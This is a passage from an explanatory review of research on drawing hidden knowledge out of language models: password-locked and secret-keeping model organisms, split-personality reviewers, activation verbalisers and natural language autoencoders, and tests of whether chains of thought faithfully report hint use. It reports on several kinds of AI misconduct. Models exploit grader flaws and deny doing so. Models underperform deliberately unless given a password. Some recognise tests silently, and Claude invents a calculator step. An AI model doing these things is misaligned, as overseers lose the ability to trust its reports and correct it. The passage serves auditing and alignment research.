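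Other researchers have trained models to hide specific information, so that they can check elicitation methods against a known answer. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained some models to give hints about a particular word without ever saying it, and others to behave as if they knew the user was a woman while denying that they knew. A separate language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the hidden information using various tools. Some tools used only the trained model's text, while others, such as the logit lens that researchers had used to read provisional moves from Leela, used its activations. Researchers have also tested verbalisers, language models that describe another model's activations in words, on models trained to hide a word.

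In most of the settings, the most effective tools had the model continue a reply it hadn't begun itself. This suggests that the training had mainly changed how the models respond to direct questions, and that the secrets could still be elicited in other ways. The secrets were also narrow, and the models had learned them in a short, separate round of training. Knowledge that a model has acquired gradually from ordinary text may not stand out as clearly in its activations.

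### Training a model to reveal what it knows

A little more training may recover what a model has been trained to withhold. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested this in 2024 on models that showed certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password. It could also restore abilities that the demonstrations had not covered, even some locked with a different password. When no demonstrations were available, rewarding correct answers often worked too, but less reliably.

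In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) further trained a copy of Llama-3.3-70B that conceals its own habits. The model had already learned to exploit fictional flaws in the system that graded its answers. One such flaw was that the grader gives higher scores to answers that mention a country's population in brackets. The model's training had also taught it to deny exploiting these flaws, and it did so every time the researchers asked.

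Dietz and colleagues added a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which they could switch on and off. With the adapter off, the model answers a user as before. They then switch it on and insert a sentence asking for an honest review of the answer. They trained the adapter on examples of many kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery, with reviews written by another language model. That model could see whether each answer followed a neutral instruction or one designed to bring out the misbehaviour, so its reviews could draw on information that wasn't obvious from the answers alone. None of the examples involved the invented flaws.

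With the adapter on, the model flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a flaw and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B with no information about the flaws flagged only 46.1% of the same exploitative answers and cleared 98.3% of the others. The ordinary Llama also had no training as a reviewer, so the gap between 46.1% and 96.6% reflects both the first model's knowledge of the flaws and its practice at writing reviews. A fairer comparison would train the same adapter on the ordinary Llama and have it review the same answers.

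The content of the reviews is stronger evidence. In them, the model often named the flaw an answer had exploited, and sometimes the fictional study that had supposedly discovered it. Even in an empty conversation, the model could list some of its trained habits, such as asking for tips in German. The adapter was trained entirely on responses from the ordinary Llama, so these details must have come from the model's earlier training.

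This doesn't show that the reviews describe what happened inside the model as it wrote an answer. The model might instead be comparing the finished answer with a memorized list of flaws. One version of the method generated reviews directly from the original answer's unchanged activations, but it was less accurate overall (85% to 87%) than the version that processed the answer again with the adapter switched on (96%).

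Dietz and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B. Each of their examples begins with an instruction that either encourages misbehaviour or doesn't. They swapped these instructions so that a response no longer followed the one that had produced it. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for a reviewer trained and tested on Gemma's own responses, and by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on responses by another model, Qwen3-14B. The second reviewer could only have used cues in the text, since Gemma had not written those responses. The researchers attribute the remaining 4.7 points to knowledge of Gemma's own reasoning. They present this as a rough estimate, and it assumes that cues in the text matter equally for both sets of responses.

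Reviewers were also poor at disclosing made-up statistics unless their training had included examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may not represent an invented number as false when writing it, in which case there would be no hidden knowledge to elicit.

### Drawn out or newly taught?

Further training is the hardest kind of elicitation to interpret, because it can put knowledge into a model as well as bring it out. If we train a model on 500 questions about birds and it then answers questions about birds correctly, it may have learned the answers from that training.

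One remedy is to test the model on facts that can't be inferred from the training examples. Suppose a model appears to have forgotten the birthdays of 200 people, and we train it on 100 of them and ask about the others. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with another's, so if the model now gets most of the second hundred right, that information must have been in its weights already. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used this design in 2024 to evaluate unlearning. When models had learned the facts in their original training, retraining them on some of the facts restored accuracy on the rest to 88% of its level before unlearning.

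Their result limits what we can conclude from a model's activations. A fact can be stored in the weights without appearing in the activations when the model reads the question, and a probe can detect only what appears there. So although Dingeto's method found almost no sign after unlearning that the model recognised the correct answers, the weights might still have stored them. Dingeto accepts this, and uses "erasure" to mean that no prompt or password restores the ability, though retraining might.

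Another remedy is to give the same training to a control model that never had the knowledge. Suppose the suspect model's accuracy on four-option questions rises from 25% to 70% after training, while the control model's rises from 25% to 35%. The training itself then seems to account for about 10 points of the suspect model's improvement, and the other 35 probably come from what it already knew. The control model has to be just as good at learning, or a difference in general ability will be mistaken for hidden knowledge.

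The amount of training also matters. A handful of demonstrations can hardly teach a model to program, so if it programs well after training on them, it must already have had most of that ability. This reasoning is weaker for a single fact, because one example can be enough to teach it.

A control model is easy to find for a model organism because its developers usually still have the version from before they planted the secret. Knowledge from a model's original training normally has no such control, since developers don't normally train a second large model on the same text with one subject left out. Testers can still use untaught facts in that case, but only ones whose answers they already know. The vault's owners could check whether a reporter works on the break-ins they understand, but not on the ones they can't detect.

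## Can another model translate activations into words?

A probe can show whether a model recognises the right answer to a question, but only after somebody has chosen the question and labelled some examples. An auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding can't do that. Verbalisers are language models meant to help by describing another model's activations in ordinary language.

### From single words to answers

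The logit lens, described earlier for Leela, is simpler and needs no second model. In a language model, it sends an activation h from an earlier layer straight to the last step, which compares it with a list of numbers for every word in the vocabulary:

softmax(Uh),

where U is a table with one row of numbers per word. Suppose h = (2, 1), and the rows for "Paris", "Berlin" and "cheese" are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0). The scores are 3, 1 and −2, so "Paris" gets a probability of 0.88 and "Berlin" 0.12. This requires no training, although later variants learn a small correction for each layer. But nobody can ask the logit lens a question, and its output is only a ranking of single words. If "Paris" comes first, we can't tell whether the model has worked out where the Eiffel Tower is or is about to recommend a holiday.

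Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) produces sentences. It copies an activation into a placeholder in a second prompt, for example one that asks what the placeholder means, and lets the model continue the text. Researchers can ask different questions about the activation by changing the prompt. This needs no training either, but it depends on the model being able to interpret a middle-layer activation where it would normally process a word.

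LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains a model to answer questions about activations in words. Each training example pairs activations with a question whose answer the researchers know from an instruction in the conversation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user tells the assistant to include a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply. The model learns to answer, from the activations, that the assistant engages the user by presenting such paradoxes. Activation Oracles, from Karvonen and colleagues (2025), add an earlier training stage in which the model learns to recover the surrounding text from activations. Researchers can then ask an oracle questions such as "What language is this text in?"

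Training makes a large difference. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) gave each method the last activation from texts of up to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and asked about the main idea and one detail. With Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1, Patchscopes scored 0.02 on the main idea and 0.04 on the detail, Activation Oracles scored 0.38 and 0.47, and LatentQA scored 0.42 and 0.53. Zhao and colleagues reran all the methods on their own data, so the scores don't necessarily rank the original systems.

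The verbaliser can also guess from the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the questions changed the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Because the training questions need known answers, researchers can train these models only on properties they already know how to label.

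### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, evaluate a description of an activation by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. They don't need questions or labels.

The method uses three copies of one language model. The first, the target, has weights that stay fixed. The second, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the target's activation inserted in place of one word, and writes four or five short snippets. The third, the reconstructor, has only the target's layers up to the one under study, plus a final linear step. It reads the description, without the original text or activation, and estimates the activation.

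The verbaliser has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and list the features that a language model would probably use to predict the next word. They trained the verbaliser to write these lists from the activation at the end of each passage, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list.

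After this warm start, they train the two together. The verbaliser writes descriptions z of an activation h, and the reconstructor turns each into an estimate AR(z). Both try to reduce the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the estimate. For the verbaliser this is reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to small errors become more likely. The reconstructor learns by ordinary correction of its estimates. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to what it produced after the warm start. The final score is

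1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose h = (0.6, 0.8) and the estimate is (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If errors average 0.08 and always guessing h̄ would give an average error of 0.4, the score is 0.8. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders 0.6 to 0.8.

In one example, the target is Claude Opus 4.6, the prompt is the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the activation comes from the line break. The verbaliser described the text as playful verse, "likely completing a joke or rhyme about a rabbit", whose next line may end in "rabbit" or "habit". Claude then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". But the description also quotes "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

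To test whether the rabbit affected Claude's output, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered Claude with the difference between its two estimates. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

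The steering vector might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude's instructions stated a reward for even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, Claude nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed the reward to a penalty in the description, and steering with the difference between the two versions produced more odd numbers. But the behaviour was fragile and apparently didn't occur through Anthropic's public interface.

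Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests in which they knew some of what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. In one test, the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably have done well on all five tests, so they show that the descriptions became more informative, but not that the descriptions were needed to get this information.

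### What the descriptions contributed to audits

The audits provide better evidence of usefulness because the researchers didn't know the answer in advance. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions referred to the language of the reply long before the reply began, and rarely to other foreign languages. This suggested that the model had learned to guess users' native languages from slight cues. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

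In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out the answer and used it. A separate method, which traces how features inside the model contribute to an output, supported this account.

The most widely reported finding concerns models that recognise a test without saying so. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers took descriptions from 50 random points in each response and counted the response if a grader found a sign of test awareness in any of them. This happened for 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate rose when the researchers steered Claude towards test awareness and fell when they steered against it. Rewriting the prompts to look more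 realistic never raised the rate. Checking more points would have flagged more responses, so the percentages don't measure how strongly Claude suspected a test. In a blackmail scenario, the method also missed suspicions that Claude had stated openly elsewhere in the response.

Finally, the researchers tested whether an automated auditor could find a planted secret. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that, like the Llama model described earlier, had learned to exploit fictional flaws in its grader and to conceal this. Without access to the training data, an auditor with the autoencoder identified the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools. The verbaliser had started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held some knowledge of the fictional flaws, and an activation may only have triggered that knowledge. This makes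 little difference for finding the secret, but it weakens the claim that the secret was in the activation.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't make each sentence true

The training score rewards whatever helps the reconstructor. A verbaliser could score well by repeating the input text, and some descriptions do quote parts of it word for word. The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a code that no reader would understand. An invented quotation barely lowers the score if the reconstructor doesn't use it or if the quotation suggests roughly the right topic.

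Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such inventions often, and further training hardly reduced them. For a passage about Korean history, for example, a description named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring words rather than appearing once. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

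Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that there is a more basic problem than invented details, which is that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. They imagine an activation that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Its description lists these words and says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list alone may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the reconstructor would do just as well with a description that listed the same words but said that the model was estimating the reader's social class. Changing the activation and watching the output could distinguish these explanations, but the reconstruction score can't.

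The reward experiment seems to count against this conceptual argument, since replacing "reward" with "penalty" changed the reconstructed activation. Šekrst and Geld reply that a word improves the score if it moves the estimate closer to the activation, whether or not it describes the activation's role correctly. They apply the same reasoning to test awareness. A state that registers artificial-looking prompts would also respond to steering and realistic rewriting, even if the model had no belief about being tested. Experiments would be needed to show how often a false account of a state's role scores as well as a true one, and Šekrst and Geld report none.

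In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) ran a related experiment on claims about the input text. He used a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 conversations. For each, he had the reconstructor turn several descriptions into estimates of the activation and checked which estimate was closest to the true one. The conversation's own description gave a closer estimate than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. He then had another model alter one claim in the right description, such as changing trademark compliance to copyright compliance. The original gave the closer estimate in only 60.2% of these comparisons, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

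The reconstructor responded more to changes in wording than to these false claims, which increased the reconstruction error (measured as an angle between vectors) by only 0.06 degrees on average. Light rewording that kept every claim the same increased it by 1.78 degrees.

The 60.2% may understate how well the reconstructor recognises true claims, because Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true. If the verbaliser had invented the word "trademark", replacing it with "copyright" would swap one false claim for another, and there would be no reason to prefer the original. The result also comes from only 35 conversations and one autoencoder. An overseer could check every claim in the test by reading the conversation. The experiment doesn't cover claims about a model's plans, which an overseer would most need help checking.

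Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited another autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B by changing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, to false alternatives and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale from chance to perfect reconstruction, but only about 2% of the specific claims made a noticeable difference. The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the audit detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The figure is probably so low because many details were not in the activation and the verbaliser had to guess them. Probes recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general topic.

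The evidence on private codes is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing a description, or translating it into French, reduced reconstruction only slightly. Denamganaï found that a typical rewrite by an outside model did 2.1% as much damage as substituting a description of another conversation. But Dingeto found codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where he knew exactly what each activation should contain. The reconstructor relied on false words that a separately trained reconstructor mostly couldn't use.

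Paraphrasing may miss such a code. Suppose a verbaliser always writes "mirror" when the object is a lamp. A paraphrase might change "mirror" to "looking glass", which the reconstructor could treat the same way, so the score would barely change even though the description was false. The tests on full-sized models make a code in the exact wording unlikely, but they don't rule out one in which an ordinary meaning stands for a different one. Dingeto's artificial scenes, with a fixed template and few possible words, may make codes much easier to develop than ordinary text does.

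### A writer's native language

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions contain information that the target can't report. They collected 849 English essays by writers with nine different native languages, and removed texts that revealed the answer directly. Qwen3-8B then had to name the writer's native language, once from the essay and once from descriptions of its own activations at random points in the essay. They ran similar tests for the age of a blog's author and the period in which a book was written. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text.

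The verbaliser received only activations, so the activations must have carried cues to the writer's native language. It is less certain that Qwen had already inferred the language from those cues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summaries for the verbaliser's warm start, and it may have noted when a text seemed to come from a non-native writer. The verbaliser could have learned this kind of inference from Sonnet. To check, one could train a copy of Qwen to write the same summaries from the text itself, then ask it about the essays. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the gap between a model's knowledge and its reports varies by model.

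In a second test, Bazzani and Mossing examined whether a description of a model's activations could reveal what caused its answer. They showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen chose the wrong option, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then tried to tell from the description whether it had. Performance improved in the first 100 rounds of training and then stopped, and none of the changes they made to the autoencoder helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other circumstances. If so, even an accurate verbaliser could only describe what a model represents, and couldn't identify which of those things determined its answer.

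More training made some descriptions less useful. After the first 100 of 500 rounds, reconstruction kept improving, but these descriptions became worse at showing how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem and when a book was written. The verbaliser may have replaced such information with details that helped the reconstructor more.

### Making descriptions easier to trust

One remedy is to reward true claims directly. In the last 50 rounds of training, Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 grade each description from 1 to 9 by checking its claims against the text and several likely continuations. This made the checkable claims much more accurate. The autoencoder became less sensitive to concepts injected by steering, but its results on the other tests did not clearly worsen.

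Grading throughout training worked badly because the verbaliser learned to be vague. For an announcement about a Korean language programme offering Cornell gift cards, the ordinary verbaliser wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola. The version graded from the start named no institution and mentioned only an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university. The grader also ignores claims it can't check, including those about the model's inner state. Better accuracy on the text may make a verbaliser more careful in general, but nobody has shown that this carries over to claims about plans or beliefs.

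Šekrst and Geld propose that each description separate what identifies an activation from claims about its role. Auditors would treat those claims as hypotheses until they had tested them, for example by editing a claim and steering the model with the difference, as in the rabbit experiment. By Šekrst and Geld's own argument, this test isn't decisive, because a model might respond to the edit much as it would to a new instruction. But it would at least expose claims that have no effect on the reconstruction or the output.

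Zhao and colleagues separate reading an activation from answering questions about it. In their system, AVPO, one model tries to recover the original text from the activation, and a second model, whose weights stay fixed, answers questions from the recovered text alone. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the fact was missing from the recovered text or the second model misread it. To train the first model, they generate eight versions of each text and train it to favor those that preserve the main idea, the details, and the names and numbers. With Llama-3.1-8B, AVPO scored 0.59 for main ideas and 0.62 for details, compared with 0.45 and 0.53 for the best earlier method they tested.

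That comparison favours AVPO somewhat, because the same model, Qwen3-32B, provided the training rewards and graded the final answers. The recovered texts also became repetitive during this stage of training. The share of texts in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from under 1% to 28%. Zhao and colleagues didn't include natural language autoencoders in the comparison. Recovering the input also solves a narrower problem, since an auditor usually has the input already and wants to know how the model interpreted it.

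Another option is to describe the difference between two models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention work on training a model to predict how fine-tuning has changed another model's behaviour. Researchers can check these predictions by running the fine-tuned model alongside the original, but they can't check a claim about a single activation this way. The method needs training examples of known changes, though, and would reveal little about habits the two models share.

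Dingeto's remedy is to change the target model instead of the verbaliser. His method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to the target during training. They have to read chosen information, such as whether a certain word occurred recently, from its activations. The target's weights adjust to minimise

L + w · C,

where L is the usual error in predicting the next word, C is the classifiers' error and w sets how much C counts. This gives the target a reason to keep the chosen information in a form that a probe can read.

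In the artificial scenes, new verbalisers trained on such a target stated the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. The improvement was smaller in Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. New probes detected 64 chosen words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, up from 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP, and the target's own predictions barely got worse. But the verbaliser's descriptions were much less reliable than the probes. When it stated that a word had occurred, it was right only 44% of the time, up from 6%.

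Dingeto therefore uses probes to check the verbaliser's claims. He simulated an adversary that replaced a true word in a description with a false one, choosing whichever replacement best preserved the reconstruction score. Probes on the RECAP model still detected the false claims with an AUROC of 0.95, while those on the ordinary model did no better than guessing. The protection covers only information that the developers chose in advance, and it fades unless they keep the classifiers in use during later training. Accurate detection also doesn't show that the target uses the information, since patching the relevant activations barely changed its behaviour.

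## Do a model's explanations match how it reached its answer?

Asking a language model how it reached an answer takes one sentence, whereas a verbaliser needs a second model, training and access to activations. The model nearly always gives a fluent reply. People do too when asked how they reached an answer, and psychologists have spent decades testing whether their replies are true.

### People's accounts of their own choices

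Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

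They also recount a 1931 experiment by the psychologist N. R. F. Maier. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Some participants had earlier been given a useless hint, in which Maier twirled a weight on a cord. All of them said the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

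Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked for their reasons judge which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than recalling what happened in their heads. Sheerness, unlike being on the right, is a plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings. If this is correct, people should be right about their reasons whenever the true cause is plausible, and outsiders should be right just as often.

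Nisbett and Bellows tested both predictions. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had excellent grades and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her intelligence, flexibility, likeability and sympathy for clients, then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. The researchers measured each detail's real influence by comparing the ratings of participants who had read it with the ratings of those who hadn't. A separate group, the observers, guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings without seeing the file.

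For intelligence, the participants' reports correlated with the real influences at 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the observers' guesses at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the participants' reports were inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers' guesses were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

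Each of these correlations compares averages for only five details, so the exact values don't mean much. The averages could also hide a few people who knew what had influenced them. In some of the other experiments, participants may have been partly right. Students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent, but one who explained that her mother used Tide may have given a real cause that acted alongside the word pair. Nisbett and Wilson accept this point, and add that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

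In a later experiment, individual people gave reasons that could not have been their real ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, one pair at a time, and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 cases, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the total was at most 26%.

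The participants who missed a swap explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. A few gave what must have been their original reason, such as liking her smile, while holding a picture of a woman who wasn't smiling. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect with jam and tea. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

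The experiment shows that a sincere, detailed explanation sounds the same whether or not it is true, so we can't judge its truth by how it sounds. It doesn't show that people's ordinary explanations are usually false. Someone holding the photograph she actually chose may describe the features that attracted her.

### Reports during the task

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked the wrong questions at the wrong time. In Ericsson and Simon's model, people can report what is in short-term memory, which holds whatever they are attending to. Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying 36 by 24 can say "144" when she gets to 36 × 4. If we ask her a day later how she did it, she will probably have forgotten that number and will have to infer her steps.

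People can't answer some questions from memory because the information was never there. A shopper who saw the stockings in one order can't remember how she would have chosen if they had been in another. Participants also can't recall why they behaved differently from a group they never met. Ericsson and Simon argue that wrong answers to such questions are weak evidence about whether people can report the steps they actually took.

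They cite card-sorting experiments in which people announced their rule as they went along. In 34,408 trials, participants put the card somewhere other than where they said they would only 11 times. Anyone who has just announced a move has a reason to carry it out, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the reports closely matched behaviour, unlike the explanations people gave for their choice of stockings.

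Reports made during a task still leave out steps that practice has made automatic, because those steps never enter short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who said that a record of someone thinking aloud is reliable "only for what it positively contains". Later experiments showed substantial forgetting or invention in explanations given after the fact, in every task, which supported Ericsson and Simon's distrust of such explanations. But the experimenters also concluded that researchers should test each kind of report rather than rely on a theory of when reports are valid.

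The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often state intermediate results. Neither side claims people can observe the process that leads from one result to the next.

### Carrying the one

The clearest example of a language model giving a false explanation involves addition. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another when it adds 36 and 59. The model runs two calculations in parallel. One is approximate, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" supports answers ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

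The researchers then asked Claude to answer in one word and, after it replied "95", to explain briefly how it got there. Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When the researchers traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of carrying.

The last-digit feature also affected Claude's output outside explicit sums. It was active when Claude predicted the publication year in a citation, a year it could work out from the journal's volume number and founding date. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

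Claude's training makes this mismatch likely. Training adjusted Claude's weights until it added correctly, and no human text describes the method that resulted. But Claude learned to explain addition by predicting what people write when they explain it, and people write about carrying. Training on human text rewards explanations for resembling human ones, whether or not they match the features that produced Claude's answer.

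Claude's explanation also fails Nisbett and Wilson's test, because a stranger who knew nothing about Claude would have guessed that it carried the one. The explanation would therefore be no evidence of self-knowledge even if it had been true. Although it is false as an account of what Claude did, it correctly shows why 36 + 59 is 95, so it is a good answer if "how did you get that?" means "what method could a person use to check that?"

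Claude gave this explanation after the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more like thinking aloud. Researchers call this a chain of thought. The same researchers found that it can be a true or false account of what the model did. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was computing the root, and the features it used were consistent with that. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers found no trace of a real calculation, but their method could have missed one.

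In a third case, the user said he had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The last step of Claude's solution was to multiply the cosine by 5. Claude therefore divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote 0.8 as the cosine, as though it had calculated that value. Changing the user's suggestion changed the cosine it wrote to match. In the square-root problem, a suggestion made no difference to the result.

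### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can change a suggestion in the prompt and observe the result with any model, because this requires no access to activations. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with various misleading cues. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning gave other reasons for choosing A and almost never mentioned the pattern. The misleading cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 tasks.

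Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models in 2025, including two trained to reason at length before answering. They added hints to the questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion or an answer hidden in the metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

*CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training method to make reasoning more faithful, explains how to score such a test. We keep only questions that the model gets right without a hint and add a hint that points to a wrong answer. The score is

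answers changed to the hinted one where the reasoning admits the hint's influence / all answers changed to the hinted one.

Suppose a model first answers 200 questions correctly, then switches to the hinted answer on 80 of them, and its explanations acknowledge the hint's influence in 32 of those 80 cases. Its score is 32/80, or 40%. Wrong hints make it easier to tell that the hint caused the error. *CRoS* also uses open-ended questions, because on a question with four options, a model merely confused by the hint could still pick the hinted answer by chance.

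Recent reasoning models usually keep their reasoning, or "thinking", separate from the answer they give the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 openly available models:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the thinking | 55.4% |
| In both the thinking and the answer | 32.3% |
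| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

The second figure is what remains after subtracting the others. Models therefore acknowledged the hint in their thinking in about 88% of cases, and in their answers in about 33%. The gap was wider for some models. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking and in none of its answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 97.8% of its thinking and 5.3% of its answers. In these cases the model can report that a hint played a part, since it has just written this in its thinking, but a user who sees only the answer doesn't find out.

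The results from 2025 and 2026 don't establish that reasoning became much more honest, because the tests used different models, hints and judges. The choice of judge alone can make a large difference. *Lie to Me* scored the same kind of responses in two ways. One language model judged 69.7% of them faithful, while a combination of word patterns and another language model gave 82.6%. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. One likely reason is that reasoning can mention a hint without stating that it influenced the answer. For example, a model might write "The user thinks it's B, but let me check" and then argue for B, and judges may reasonably disagree about whether it has acknowledged the hint's influence. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also reported a change for the worse in monitorability,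 meaning that the model's written reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

### Silence, invention and lucky guesses

Very different explanations can score low on these tests. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to change its answer from A to B. The model might list real considerations in favour of B and never mention the professor. That explanation could be true but incomplete, like the report of someone who thinks aloud but leaves out their most practised steps. Or the model might write that it looked up B in a textbook, which is false in the same way as Claude's calculator. An auditor can use the incomplete explanation as long as she remembers Duncker's remark, but the false one would mislead her.

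The tests are worse at detecting an explanation that is right by luck. A model could learn to write "the professor's opinion influenced me" whenever a prompt contains a professor's opinion. It would score 100%, because the score counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer. But the model would be applying a theory that happened to fit, as Nisbett and Bellows's participants apparently did when they rated intelligence.

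We could address this by adapting Maier's useless hint and adding questions where the professor recommends the answer that the model already gives without him. If the model says he influenced it just as often on these questions, its claims don't depend on what caused its answer. His opinion might still have made the model more confident, so we would also have to check whether it raised the probability of that answer. Even a model that passed could be guessing well from the text, for example by noticing that the question was hard and an expert's opinion would probably matter. To rule this out, we would have to compare the model with an observer who sees the same text, as researchers also do when they test for introspection.

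### When the model needs its reasoning

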